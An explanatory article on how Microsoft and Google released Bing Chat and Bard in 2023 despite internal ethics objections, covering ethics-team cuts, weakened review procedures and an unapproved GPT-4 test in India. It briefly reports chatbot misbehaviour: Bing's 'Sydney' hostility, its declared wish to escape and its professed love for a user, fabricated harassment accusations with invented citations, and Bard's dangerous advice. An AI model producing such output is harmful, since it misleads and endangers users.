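# The New York Times report "In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution" (2023)

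## What did the article report, and what prompted it?

"In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution" is a news article by Nico Grant and Karen Weise, which the New York Times published on 7 April 2023. Grant and Weise reported that both companies had released chatbots to the public over objections from their own ethics and safety staff. Microsoft's was Bing Chat, a feature of its Bing search engine that ran on technology from the start-up OpenAI. Google's was Bard. (Microsoft later renamed its chatbot Copilot, and Google renamed Bard Gemini.)

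The headline claims that executives went ahead despite staff objections, and that they did so because they were racing a rival. The first claim is about events and the second is about cause, so they need different evidence.

The article quotes an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things that the company could fix later. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of the ways in which AI could lead to disaster, quotes the email, citing the article, and treats it as a sign that companies compete to be first to market rather than safest. The survey pairs it with a remark that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made at the launch of the new Bing, "A race starts today." Nadella said that in public, but objections that staff raise in private reach a newspaper only if somebody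 talks or hands over a document, so the article's reliability depends a good deal on the reliability of such sources.

### From ChatGPT to the article

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, gained more than a million users in its first five days, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*. Announcements followed over the next four months.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
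- January 2023: Microsoft announces that it will invest billions more in OpenAI, on top of the $3 billion that Mollman (2023), in *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now*, traced to 2019 and 2021.
- 6 February: Google announces Bard, which it is still testing.
- 7 February: Microsoft presents Bing Chat.
- 8 February: Google shows Bard at an event in Paris. Bard gets a fact wrong, and the company loses $100 billion in market value.
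- Later in February: Microsoft limits the length of Bing Chat's conversations after users report disturbing ones.
- Mid-March: news breaks that Microsoft has eliminated its Ethics and Society team, which helped product teams apply the company's AI principles.
- 14 March: OpenAI introduces GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 21 March: Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain, through a waiting list.
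- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, publishes an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- 7 April: the Times publishes Grant and Weise's article.

### Why chatbots state falsehoods, and what internal review is for

Both chatbots are large language models with a chat interface. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It answers a question by picking a likely word, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again until the reply is complete. Developers also tune the model using people's ratings of its answers. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI had spent two years doing this with "a crowd of humans" who could give a poor answer a thumbs down.

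The prediction step does not check sentences against the facts, and human raters catch only some of the errors. The model can produce a false sentence about as easily as a true one if it is worded the way true ones usually are, and when the model lacks information, it fills the gap in the same confident tone. Researchers call this hallucination. In Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice president of search, compared it to a child who feels obliged to answer a question and, not knowing the answer, makes up a plausible one.

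Columbia Journalism Review's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence, and the news* (2023) retold a case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT for a list of academics facing allegations of sexual harassment. The list included a law professor who says nobody has ever accused him of harassing a student, and it cited a Washington Post article that does not exist. When the Post asked Bing the same question, the chatbot repeated the accusation, citing an op-ed in which the professor had complained about ChatGPT's false accusation.

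A search engine is an awkward place for a language model, and people at Google said so before Bard opened. Fortune (2023) reported on 3 March that an employee had asked at a company-wide meeting why the first big application should be search, which is about finding true information. The employee pointed out that Bard and ChatGPT are "large language models, not knowledge models", according to a court exhibit from the US Department of Justice. Jack Krawczyk, the product lead for Bard, replied that "Bard is not search", but conceded that Google could not stop people from trying to use it that way.

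Internal review, a company's own assessment of the harm a product might do, is supposed to catch this kind of problem before release. It can lead the company to change, delay or reject the product. Practice varied between companies. At Microsoft, the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules, helped review "sensitive use cases", a spokesperson told Fortune (2023). At Meta, Facebook's parent company, employees had to answer questions about the risks of publicising their work, including how outsiders might misinterpret it, and public relations staff looked over some projects.

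Companies had less settled procedures for this than for privacy or data security, and executives decide how much force a review has. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the people warning of harm had never had much power: "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting."

### Why both companies had waited

Microsoft and Google both had experience with chatbots before 2023, and both had reasons to be nervous about them. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and imitated their language. Trolls soon got it to call for a race war and suggest that Hitler was right. Microsoft took it down in less than a day.

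Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said seven years later that the company had learned from Tay to build chatbots under better rules, not to give them up. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls Tay the founding event of Microsoft's AI governance. Within two years the company had published formal AI principles and set up the AETHER Committee, one of the first bodies of its kind at a technology company. Scott said that because of this groundwork, staff knew how to prepare a launch when OpenAI's new technology arrived, so there was less internal resistance than one might imagine. Mollman reported the remark on 10 February 2023, three days after the Bing event. Eight days later Mollman (2023) described how the same chatbot had left a Times columnist "deeply unsettled". Scott's account is also hard to reconcile with Grant and Weise's, though "less resistance" still allows for some.

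Google engineer Daniel De Freitas had started a chatbot called Meena as a side project, and some colleagues worried that it would end up like Tay. Google described Meena in a research paper in 2020, and the team asked to release it to the public, even in a limited form. Leadership refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager quoted on the record in Fox Business' account. The team renamed the program LaMDA and kept improving it, and Google later used it to run Bard. De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the project's two leading researchers, left in late 2021 to found a start-up where they could release chatbots.

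Google had commercial as well as safety reasons for caution. Search advertising brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2022, and a chatbot that gives one answer leaves less room for advertisements. It could also make Google liable if the answer did harm. Gebru thought Google had been slow because it had no business reason strong enough to risk its reputation, and that ChatGPT might now have given it one. If she was right, much of the caution that Google relaxed in 2023 had been commercial, and Google relaxed it because its business incentives had changed.

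### The push for faster approvals

By January 2023 these companies, and Meta too, were under internal pressure to move faster. Three months before ChatGPT came out, Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot, which its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said was boring "because it was made safe". In November 2022 it withdrew Galactica, a tool for summarising scientific research, after three days of criticism over inaccurate and biased output. The public then embraced ChatGPT, even though it also makes many errors.

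The Philadelphia Inquirer drew on interviews with six current and former employees of Google and Meta. One of them said that Meta staff had been sharing memos that urged the company to speed up its approval of AI products. On Google, the paper relayed an earlier Times report: the company had issued a "code red" about launching AI products and had proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing harms. A proposal is only a proposal, but Victor, in *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, described a Bard team that had in fact sped up a great deal. Managers asked for "Bard speed". Legal reviews of new features could start and end within a day, and a feature that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. (A legal review is a different thing from an ethics review, and one can shrink without the other.)

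Some Google engineers thought the change was overdue because they believed the safety process had kept good technology off the market for fear of bad publicity. Others in the field agreed with OpenAI that once a company has dealt with the predictable harms, it can learn about the real ones only by releasing the product. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team until Elon Musk disbanded it, expected companies to sideline their internal critics as they rushed to catch up with OpenAI. The news about Microsoft's Ethics and Society team came two months later.

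### The pause letter

People were already arguing about an AI race when the Times article appeared. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, describing the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". More than 20,000 people had signed the letter by mid-April. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) covered both the letter and the staff cuts on 29 March.

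The letter drew immediate criticism. Emily Bender, a linguist whose research it cited, said it misrepresented her work and was "dripping with #Aihype". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought it made present harms harder to tackle, Columbia Journalism Review reported. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* noted that some people first listed as signatories had never signed, and that the institute's main funder was Musk, who had his own AI ambitions.

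Many who signed the letter also had little faith in it. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and one, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". They shared a belief that the field was moving too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public to take notice. One thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being careful. The sample was small and included only signatories, so it is weak evidence of what the field at large thought.

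The letter's signatories asked laboratories to stop training bigger models because they feared what later systems might do. Grant and Weise wrote about two products that people could already use, so a reader who thought the letter overblown could still find the article troubling.

### How to weigh reports of this kind

Schillace's email is good evidence that a senior person at Microsoft held a certain view and shared it with colleagues, but much weaker evidence that anyone skipped a test because of it. The question about "knowledge models" is better evidence of timing than of attitudes among senior managers. Fortune printed it on 3 March, so Google's managers had heard the objection before they opened Bard on 21 March. Reporters also see only the documents a source chose to pass on, and may never see later replies.

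Unnamed employees can describe things no document records, such as what a vice president said in a meeting, but readers cannot check what they say. An account is somewhat more credible when it has many sources. Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google employees for a later report on Bard, according to 9to5Google's *Googlers say Bard AI is 'useless'*, whereas the story of the Meta memos relies on one person. On-the-record confirmation is stronger evidence. Unnamed insiders said Google had refused to release Meena, Nemade said so under his own name, and a Google spokesman agreed that the company had barred the chatbot from wider release, for "various reasons". Interviewing more people does not remove the bias that arises because employees who were happy with a launch have little reason to contact a journalist.

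Company replies need careful reading because they often answer a slightly different question from the one reporters asked. When Microsoft cut its ethics team, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company "remains committed" to responsible AI and that its growing investment sometimes meant "adjusting team structures". The spokesperson conceded the cut but disputed what it meant for that commitment. Microsoft had some basis for this, since Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that three other groups at the company were still working on responsible AI.

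Google responded in the same way about Bard. Bloomberg had reported that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled her own team's risk assessment. In the reply quoted in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*, Google did not dispute the unfavourable assessment, but said that a group of senior leaders had found a "limited experimental launch" appropriate.

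Google also flatly denied firing Gebru, who said in 2020 that it had done so after a quarrel over a paper on the risks of language models, so the two sides dispute the event itself. Reid, the vice president who compared language models to children, testified at Google's antitrust trial and denied that the company had rushed Bard out. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* openly scorned her denial. Testimony carries more weight than a press statement because a witness who lies risks prosecution. But "rushed" is a judgement about pace, and a witness can reject it in good faith without disputing any date in the timeline.

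## What happened inside Microsoft?

In the autumn of 2022 John Montgomery, Microsoft's corporate vice president of AI, met the Ethics and Society team to explain why the company was moving most of its members elsewhere. He said Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting "very very high" pressure on managers to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Platformer obtained an audio recording of the meeting, so this account does not depend on an employee's memory or goodwill.

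The meeting probably came before ChatGPT. The team learned of its final closure on 6 March 2023, which Platformer put at about five months after the meeting. That would place the meeting in early October 2022, nearly two months before ChatGPT's release. If so, Microsoft was already in a hurry before ChatGPT became a hit and before Google became alarmed. Microsoft did see Google as a rival, though. When it relaunched Bing, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

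### The Ethics and Society team

A former member of the Ethics and Society team told Platformer that product staff would read the Office of Responsible AI's principles and say they didn't know how to apply them. The team would then show them how, or write rules where none existed, the former member said. The team also designed a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which designers tried to imagine the harm a product could do while they could still change it. Its last big job was to look for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology across its products.

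The team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. The reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. One member asked Montgomery on the call to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. Montgomery declined, because "the pressures remain the same". He said the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, since more of its work would now happen inside product teams. On 6 March 2023, he told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of layoffs affecting 10,000 employees.

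Microsoft's defence was that its AI ethics work had moved to other teams and grown. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, quoted a spokesperson who said that over six years the company had put more people on its product teams to make sure they followed the AI principles, and had enlarged the Office of Responsible AI. Neither this statement nor the one Microsoft gave Platformer includes a headcount, so outsiders cannot tell how far the growth made up for the loss of the central team. Microsoft had moved most of that team to other parts of the company in October and cut only the roughly seven people who remained. Meyer also pointed out that large technology companies were cutting staff everywhere that spring, and a central team whose work overlapped with other teams' was an obvious target.

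One argument for spreading such people around is that a specialist who sits with the engineers sees a problem earlier than a central team that hears about the product late. But the specialist may answer to the manager whose launch is at stake. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft some years before and believed the company had sincerely built ethical principles into its whole organisation. She told Meyer, however, that the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra central team.

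### Sam Schillace's email

Grant and Weise quoted an email in which Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things that Microsoft could fix later. On its own, the email is weak evidence of company policy. Microsoft has many executives with strong opinions, and a colleague who disagreed with Schillace was free to ignore the email or argue with it. The quoted sentence also doesn't specify which things he meant. Many careful engineers would agree with it if he meant a clumsy menu or a slow page.

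Montgomery, by contrast, was passing on the wishes of the two people who could set policy, and he gave those wishes as the reason for a decision the company had already made. The recording makes it more likely that Schillace's email reflected a view common among senior managers, but it cannot show that he was thinking of ethical objections.

Whether a company can fix a problem later also depends on the product. Microsoft can correct a chatbot's tone for every user overnight, but it can't recall images that an image generator has already made.

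### The memo on Bing Image Creator

Bing Image Creator uses OpenAI's DALL-E to make pictures from written descriptions. Microsoft launched it in a few countries in October 2022, the same month it shrank the Ethics and Society team. The team had tested the tool earlier that year and described its findings in a memo, which Platformer quoted.

When the testers typed in an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, they got images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team thought this would hurt artists' incomes, since anybody could now get a picture in an artist's style without paying the artist. It also thought that few artists had agreed to let developers train models on their work, and that many did not know this was happening.

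The team also worried about ownership. OpenAI had changed its terms to give users "full ownership rights" over the images they made with DALL-E. The team wrote that if the program had in effect reproduced somebody's painting, it was "ethically suspect" to tell the user that they owned the result.

The memo framed much of this in terms of Microsoft's own interests: artists would complain, the public would react badly, and the company's brand would suffer, so Microsoft should act first. The memo proposed blocking prompts that named living artists and creating a marketplace where searching for an artist's name would bring up that artist's work for sale. The block would have removed the easiest way to copy an artist, although users could still have described a style without naming anyone. The marketplace would have sent some buyers to the artists but would not have stopped the copying.

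Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither of these things before launching the tool in its test countries. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts can be true, because the employees were describing two particular measures and Microsoft didn't identify its changes. Repeating the memo's test on the released version would have shown whether the changes worked.

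In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a competing image generator, accusing it of training on more than 12 million Getty images without permission. The lawsuit did not concern Microsoft, but it suggests that the team had identified a serious legal question months before it reached a court.

The memo is about pictures, so it cannot confirm Grant and Weise's report that staff objected to Bing Chat. It does show how Microsoft handled a written warning about another product built on OpenAI's technology a few months earlier, under the same pressure. Managers took some notice of the warning, but Microsoft launched the product without the remedies proposed in it.

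### Bing Chat after its release

Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, and its rude and aggressive replies soon circulated. A two-hour conversation with it left Kevin Roose, a Times columnist, "frightened", Mollman reported. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot wrote that its name was really Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved Roose, and that he was "not happily married".

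On 15 February Microsoft wrote on its blog that some people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which it "didn't fully envision". It then limited users to five exchanges per session and fifty per day, as Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* reports. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so one strange answer makes another more likely. Starting afresh after five exchanges stops this from building up. Microsoft slowly relaxed the limit as it improved the system.

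It is harder to say how much Microsoft could have foreseen. Sydney was a code name that the company had given its chatbot years earlier, and a spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user there wrote on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had told them "you are irrelevant and doomed". Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* noted that such complaints were still online in February, and that the psychologist Gary Marcus, among others, had drawn attention to them. Complaints are easy to miss on a support forum, and the people preparing the launch may never have seen these. Still, Microsoft's remark about "social entertainment" explains why people held long conversations with a search engine but does little to explain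 the hostile replies, about which the company had already received complaints.

OpenAI had also warned Microsoft, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Digital Trends summarised. The warning fits what happened, but it became public when both companies were selling OpenAI's technology, sometimes to the same customers, and people at OpenAI had a reason to make Microsoft look careless.

Microsoft tested Bing Chat before release. In a paper prepared for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the company described several rounds of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Some testers acted as hostile users, while others used the chatbot in ordinary ways to see what would go wrong by accident. Microsoft also built automatic measurements of harmful content, successful attempts to get around the safeguards, and "ungrounded" answers. In an April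 paper on the new Bing, Microsoft (2023) defined a grounded answer as one supported by the chatbot's sources, such as web pages it has just retrieved.

This last measurement suits a search engine. It would catch an error like Bing's claim that a law professor had committed harassment, which cited an op-ed that contradicted the claim, but it is of little use with a declaration of love, which has no source to check against. In its account of the launch for the summit, Microsoft listed the limit on conversation length among its measures for managing risk, "to limit conversational drift". It did not mention there that it had imposed the limit after the launch, or explain why so much testing had failed to prevent the replies that made the limit necessary.

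According to the same paper, a Responsible AI Council of senior managers, researchers and policy staff made the final decision on hard cases. Its chairs were Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott. By Montgomery's account, Scott was also one of the two executives pushing for speed. An executive in both roles has the authority to stop a product, which a team of seven lacked, but also has a strong reason to release it.

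### The test in India

Microsoft did not follow its own safety review procedures at least once, in 2022, when it tested a version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved the model.

Accounts differ on whose board this was. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of the US Congress who wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it OpenAI's. Microsoft described it as a joint board of the two companies, with procedures dating from 2021, and had no obvious reason to say it shared a board that it had bypassed. The two companies agreed on levels of capability above which a model needed the board's review before its first release. Their teams then wrote up the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft said that GPT-4 had gone through this process, which can be true of the finished model even though an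 earlier version had already reached users in India.

Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told the Times that the test had not involved GPT-4, but the company later admitted that it had. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* dates the admission to April 2026, after an investigation by the New Yorker. That date must be wrong, because Warren and Trahan wrote about the reversal in August 2024. They attributed it to a former OpenAI employee's disclosures and to questions from the press. It is unclear whether the chatbot that called an Indian user "doomed" in November 2022 was running on GPT-4 or on one of the older models that Microsoft had been testing in India.

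According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's investigation, Microsoft went ahead with the test even though OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one.

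The test came up again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, when the company dissolved her team, Piedmont Exedra reported. Campbell cited the Indian deployment as a case where people had not followed a safety process. She also said the model itself had not posed a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She wanted to set "strong precedents" while the technology was still weak, so that people would reliably follow the process once it was more powerful.

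Campbell's remark about the risk is credible partly because it did not help the side that called her. It also limits what critics can conclude from the episode. Microsoft broke a procedure, but nobody has tied a serious injury to the breach. The trial did not settle whether the breach mattered, because the jury found on 18 May that Musk had sued too late, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Enters the Political Mainstream & Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit*.

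Microsoft noted in its summit paper that the two companies had set up the board well before any regulation required one. The companies could skip the review without answering to a regulator. Microsoft has since asked for outside rules. In September 2026 it joined other AI companies in urging caution with the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Joins AI Firms Calling for Caution With Cutting-Edge Models* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk* that Brad Smith called a month later for global regulation with an emergency brake for developers and incident reports. Such a reporting rule might have required Microsoft to disclose the Indian test in 2022, before a former OpenAI employee did, depending on how regulators defined an incident.

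## What happened inside Google?

Grant and Weise reported that two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team assessed Bard before its release and recommended waiting. Google opened the chatbot to the public anyway. Bloomberg published a similar account on 19 April, twelve days after the Times. Jen Gennai, who led the team, has defended her actions. According to Google's profile *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, she helped write the company's AI Principles in 2017 and founded the team a year later to make sure products followed them.

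### The code red and the release thresholds

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's senior leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and became willing to take more risk. Insurance Journal reprinted Bloomberg's investigation, which also drew on internal documents, as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Grant and Weise report that Google's chief lawyer, Kent Walker, also told research and safety executives at a meeting that AI now came before everything else.

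Some people welcomed the change. One former employee said engineers had often struggled to get access to Google's best models and had started projects by playing with other companies' models. Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who had described Google's refusal to release Meena, saw "some positive changes" from the code red.

That same month Gennai called a meeting of the Responsible Innovation team and suggested that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Google scored each product's readiness for public release in several categories. In some, such as child safety, engineers still had to reach 100 percent. For "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, Gennai said that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, rather than 99 percent.

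A company with thresholds like these can relax its standards without changing its tests, because a product that used to fail can now pass with the same score. How much the change would matter depends on what the percentages measure, which Bloomberg did not report. If they were the share of test questions that a product handled acceptably, lowering the threshold from 99 to 80 would allow up to twenty bad answers in every hundred instead of one. However, Gennai was speaking tentatively and about products in general, and Bloomberg did not give Bard's score.

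### What employees found when they tested Bard

The error in Bard's February demonstration was about the James Webb Space Telescope. Staff called the presentation "rushed" and "botched", according to *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting that Bard A.I. isn't...* (Elias, 2023). Company leaders asked every employee to spend a few hours testing Bard and rewriting its wrong answers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said that about 80,000 employees had tried it by the time it opened to the public, in a memo quoted in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023).

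One Google employee who asked Bard how to land a plane regularly got advice that would have led to a crash. Another asked about scuba diving and thought the answers "would likely result in serious injury or death". A third called Bard "a pathological liar". In February an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong, Insurance Journal reported.

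Google had asked its staff to look for bad answers, so it's no surprise that they found some. The messages are good evidence of what Google knew in February, because Bloomberg saw screenshots of the internal discussion. They are weaker evidence about the product Google released in March, because they don't show how often Bard gave such answers or how many of the faults engineers had fixed by then. A high fairness score would not have ruled out the bad diving instructions, because they were equally wrong for all users.

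Besides the question about "knowledge models", the company-wide meeting on 2 March included another hostile one, from an employee who thought that launching AI looked like "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy". Pichai disagreed, pointing to Google's long record of AI research, and told staff that "when we launch, we'll make clear it's an experimental product". He spoke as if Google would launch, in the same month that Gennai dealt with her reviewers' evaluation.

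### The dispute over the risk evaluation

The reviewers warned that Bard was prone to "inaccurate and dangerous statements", according to Grant and Weise. They also worried that users might become emotionally attached to it or use it to harass others on a large scale. Bloomberg's sources likewise said the evaluation found that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, published in 2024 or later, a former employee said the reviewers had called the model unsafe and said Google should not turn it on.

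The reviewers almost certainly advised against release, and Gennai does not deny it in her public replies. But the agreement between the three articles is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people can have read the evaluation and the same person may have spoken to more than one newsroom.

The reviewers who "tried to block" Bard, in Grant and Weise's words, had to persuade someone else to stop it. Neither Gennai nor her critics describe a team that could stop a launch itself, though they disagree about how Google should have treated the review. Gennai's defence, as Fox Business relayed it, was that Bard was a preview product and that the usual review steps did not typically apply to demos. The former employee rejected this with an obscenity, but also said that product teams could refuse when reviewers asked to test something, because the two groups answered to different managers and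 nothing forced them to work together. Two of Bloomberg's sources likewise called ethics reviews of products "almost entirely voluntary", with exceptions for Google Cloud and for sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children.

Accounts still differ on how Gennai changed the reviewers' document. Grant and Weise reported that she edited it and played down the risks, and the former employee who spoke to Fox Business also said that she had edited the reviewers' responses. Gennai told Bloomberg that she had "added to the list of potential risks" and passed the result to senior leaders from the product, research and business sides of the company. Both accounts could be true, because an editor can add risks to a list while making each one sound milder or removing the advice at the end. Comparing the reviewers' draft with the version that went to the leaders could settle the question.

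If senior leaders made the final decision, as Gennai says, the edit matters more, because reviewers who can only advise depend entirely on what those leaders read. If the leaders saw a plain recommendation to wait and rejected it, they knowingly took a risk, and whether it was reasonable is debatable. If the recommendation never reached them, the review failed to advise them, which was all it could do.

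In response to the Fox Business article, Google said these were "old claims" from a single former employee and that they misrepresented how it launches AI products. This objection somewhat weakens that article, which relies on one unnamed source with a low opinion of the company, but not Bloomberg's, which attributed the story of the evaluation to several people and printed Gennai's reply.

### Release as an "experiment"

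Senior leaders approved Bard on the understanding that Google would keep training it, strengthen its guardrails and add disclaimers. At first Bard worked only in English, and users had to join a waiting list. "Things will go wrong," Pichai told staff on the day it opened, adding that Google had invited 10,000 "trusted testers" to try it first. Bard immediately had a harmless mishap when a security researcher asked about the US government's antitrust case against Google and it replied that it hoped the court would break up the company.

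Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public would forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment." If Gennai was right about demos, the label also put Bard in a category that Google reviewed less strictly. Pichai had a better argument for the label. He argued that chatbots improve as more people use them, which is close to OpenAI's case for learning from release. But the label protects users only if they take it seriously or if it leads fewer people to use the product. A diver who trusts a bad answer is in the same danger whatever Google calls the product. The waiting list probably did more for safety than the name, because it limited how many people could get a bad answer while engineers were still working on the model.

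Some employees told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors. Outside coverage supports part of this. A review in Fortune (2023) on 27 March found Bard "tamer than Bing" and deliberately restrained most of the time. 9to5Google credited Google with telling users on the product itself that Bard might display inaccurate information, which it said competitors did not do. However, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Bard soon after it opened and told Fortune (2023) that its safety features were easy to get around.

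Google seems to have avoided most of the hostility and declarations of love that had embarrassed Microsoft when Bing Chat produced them. But tameness is also the wrong measure for much of what the reviewers feared, because a polite chatbot can still give fatal advice about landing a plane.

In May 2023 Pichai wrote in the Financial Times that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", according to PYMNTS's *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ as Microsoft Launches Upgrades*. A month earlier, Google had told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied its principles. But its responsible AI team had lost at least three people, including its head of governance and programmes, in the January 2023 layoffs.

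### Earlier disputes over research

Before employees reviewed Bard, several of their colleagues had already faced professional consequences for criticising Google's AI. Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left in December 2020, and Mitchell left in February 2021. Bloomberg described both as pushed out, which Google disputes in Gebru's case. More than a dozen current and former employees called their departures a turning point. Google promised in 2021 to double the number of people working on AI ethics, but one former employee said that managers still discouraged work on fairness and that doing this work hurt the employee's performance review.

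El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a research scientist, left Google in February 2023. In late 2022 he had co-written a paper that he said showed a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on very broad data) cannot be large, robust and privacy-preserving all at once. A robust model keeps working properly when some of its training data is false or malicious, and a privacy-preserving one doesn't reveal what that data contained. If the result holds for chatbots, a developer who wants both properties has to build a smaller model, while the companies were competing to build larger ones. Google questioned his participation in the research under its name. He offered to use his academic affiliation instead of defending the work through the company's process. He told Bloomberg that anyone who hoped to keep a job at Google had to "serve the system and not contradict it".

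These disputes were about research papers, so they can't show that Google handled Bard badly. But they help explain why employees working on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile. They also make Google's priorities look odd. Research papers, including those about the dangers of chatbots, were among the few things that had to go through an ethics review, while a chatbot itself might not need one, according to Bloomberg's sources.

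### What became of the team

Google gave a different account of its reviews at the end of the year. Its *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) said that the company reviewed all generative AI projects against its principles and had carried out more than 500 such reviews that year, over twice as many as before. The practice may have changed after April, when Bloomberg's sources called most reviews voluntary. The figure would be more useful alongside the number of products that the reviewers delayed or changed.

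Google later split up its Responsible Innovation team. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that Gennai left as director in January 2024 and that four people familiar with the changes said Google was restructuring the team. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but would not give details. About 90 percent of the team moved to Trust and Safety, which deals with abuse of Google's products, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

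The former employee who spoke to Fox Business said that risk assessments then shifted from a model's potential harm to users to its potential harm to the business. Google's own update confirms that the company was folding AI reviews into its company-wide system for managing business risk. But the update also lists bias, misinformation and other harms to the public among the risks reviewers assess, so the former employee probably overstated the shift.

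In April 2024 Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Google's research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. He told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the teams would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" and that Google was standardising its requirements for launching AI features.

The rules that reviewers apply have changed too. Google's original principles ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. The company dropped that promise in February 2025 (Nusca, 2025), so a reviewer who objects to a military project can no longer cite a written ban.

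### How Google reviews models now

Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that approves each new model, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February. Products built on the models go through separate expert reviews. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, Google also tests whether a model has reached a "Critical Capability Level". At such a level, a model without extra safeguards could do severe harm, for example by helping with cyberattacks or manipulating people on a large scale. A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on longer-term risks.

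This system is more formal than the one used for Bard, and it involves some outsiders. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent testers, including Apollo Research. It also published a report on why it had judged the model safe to release. Outside testers have their own copies of their findings, which makes it harder for a manager to soften them unnoticed.

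Google has not always been that open. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had promised governments at a summit in Seoul to be open about such tests, and that a company spokesperson did not say whether the British or American safety institutes had evaluated the model. Google published the card after the release, too late to inform the decisions of people who had already begun using the model, and an AI governance expert told Fortune that it was "meager".

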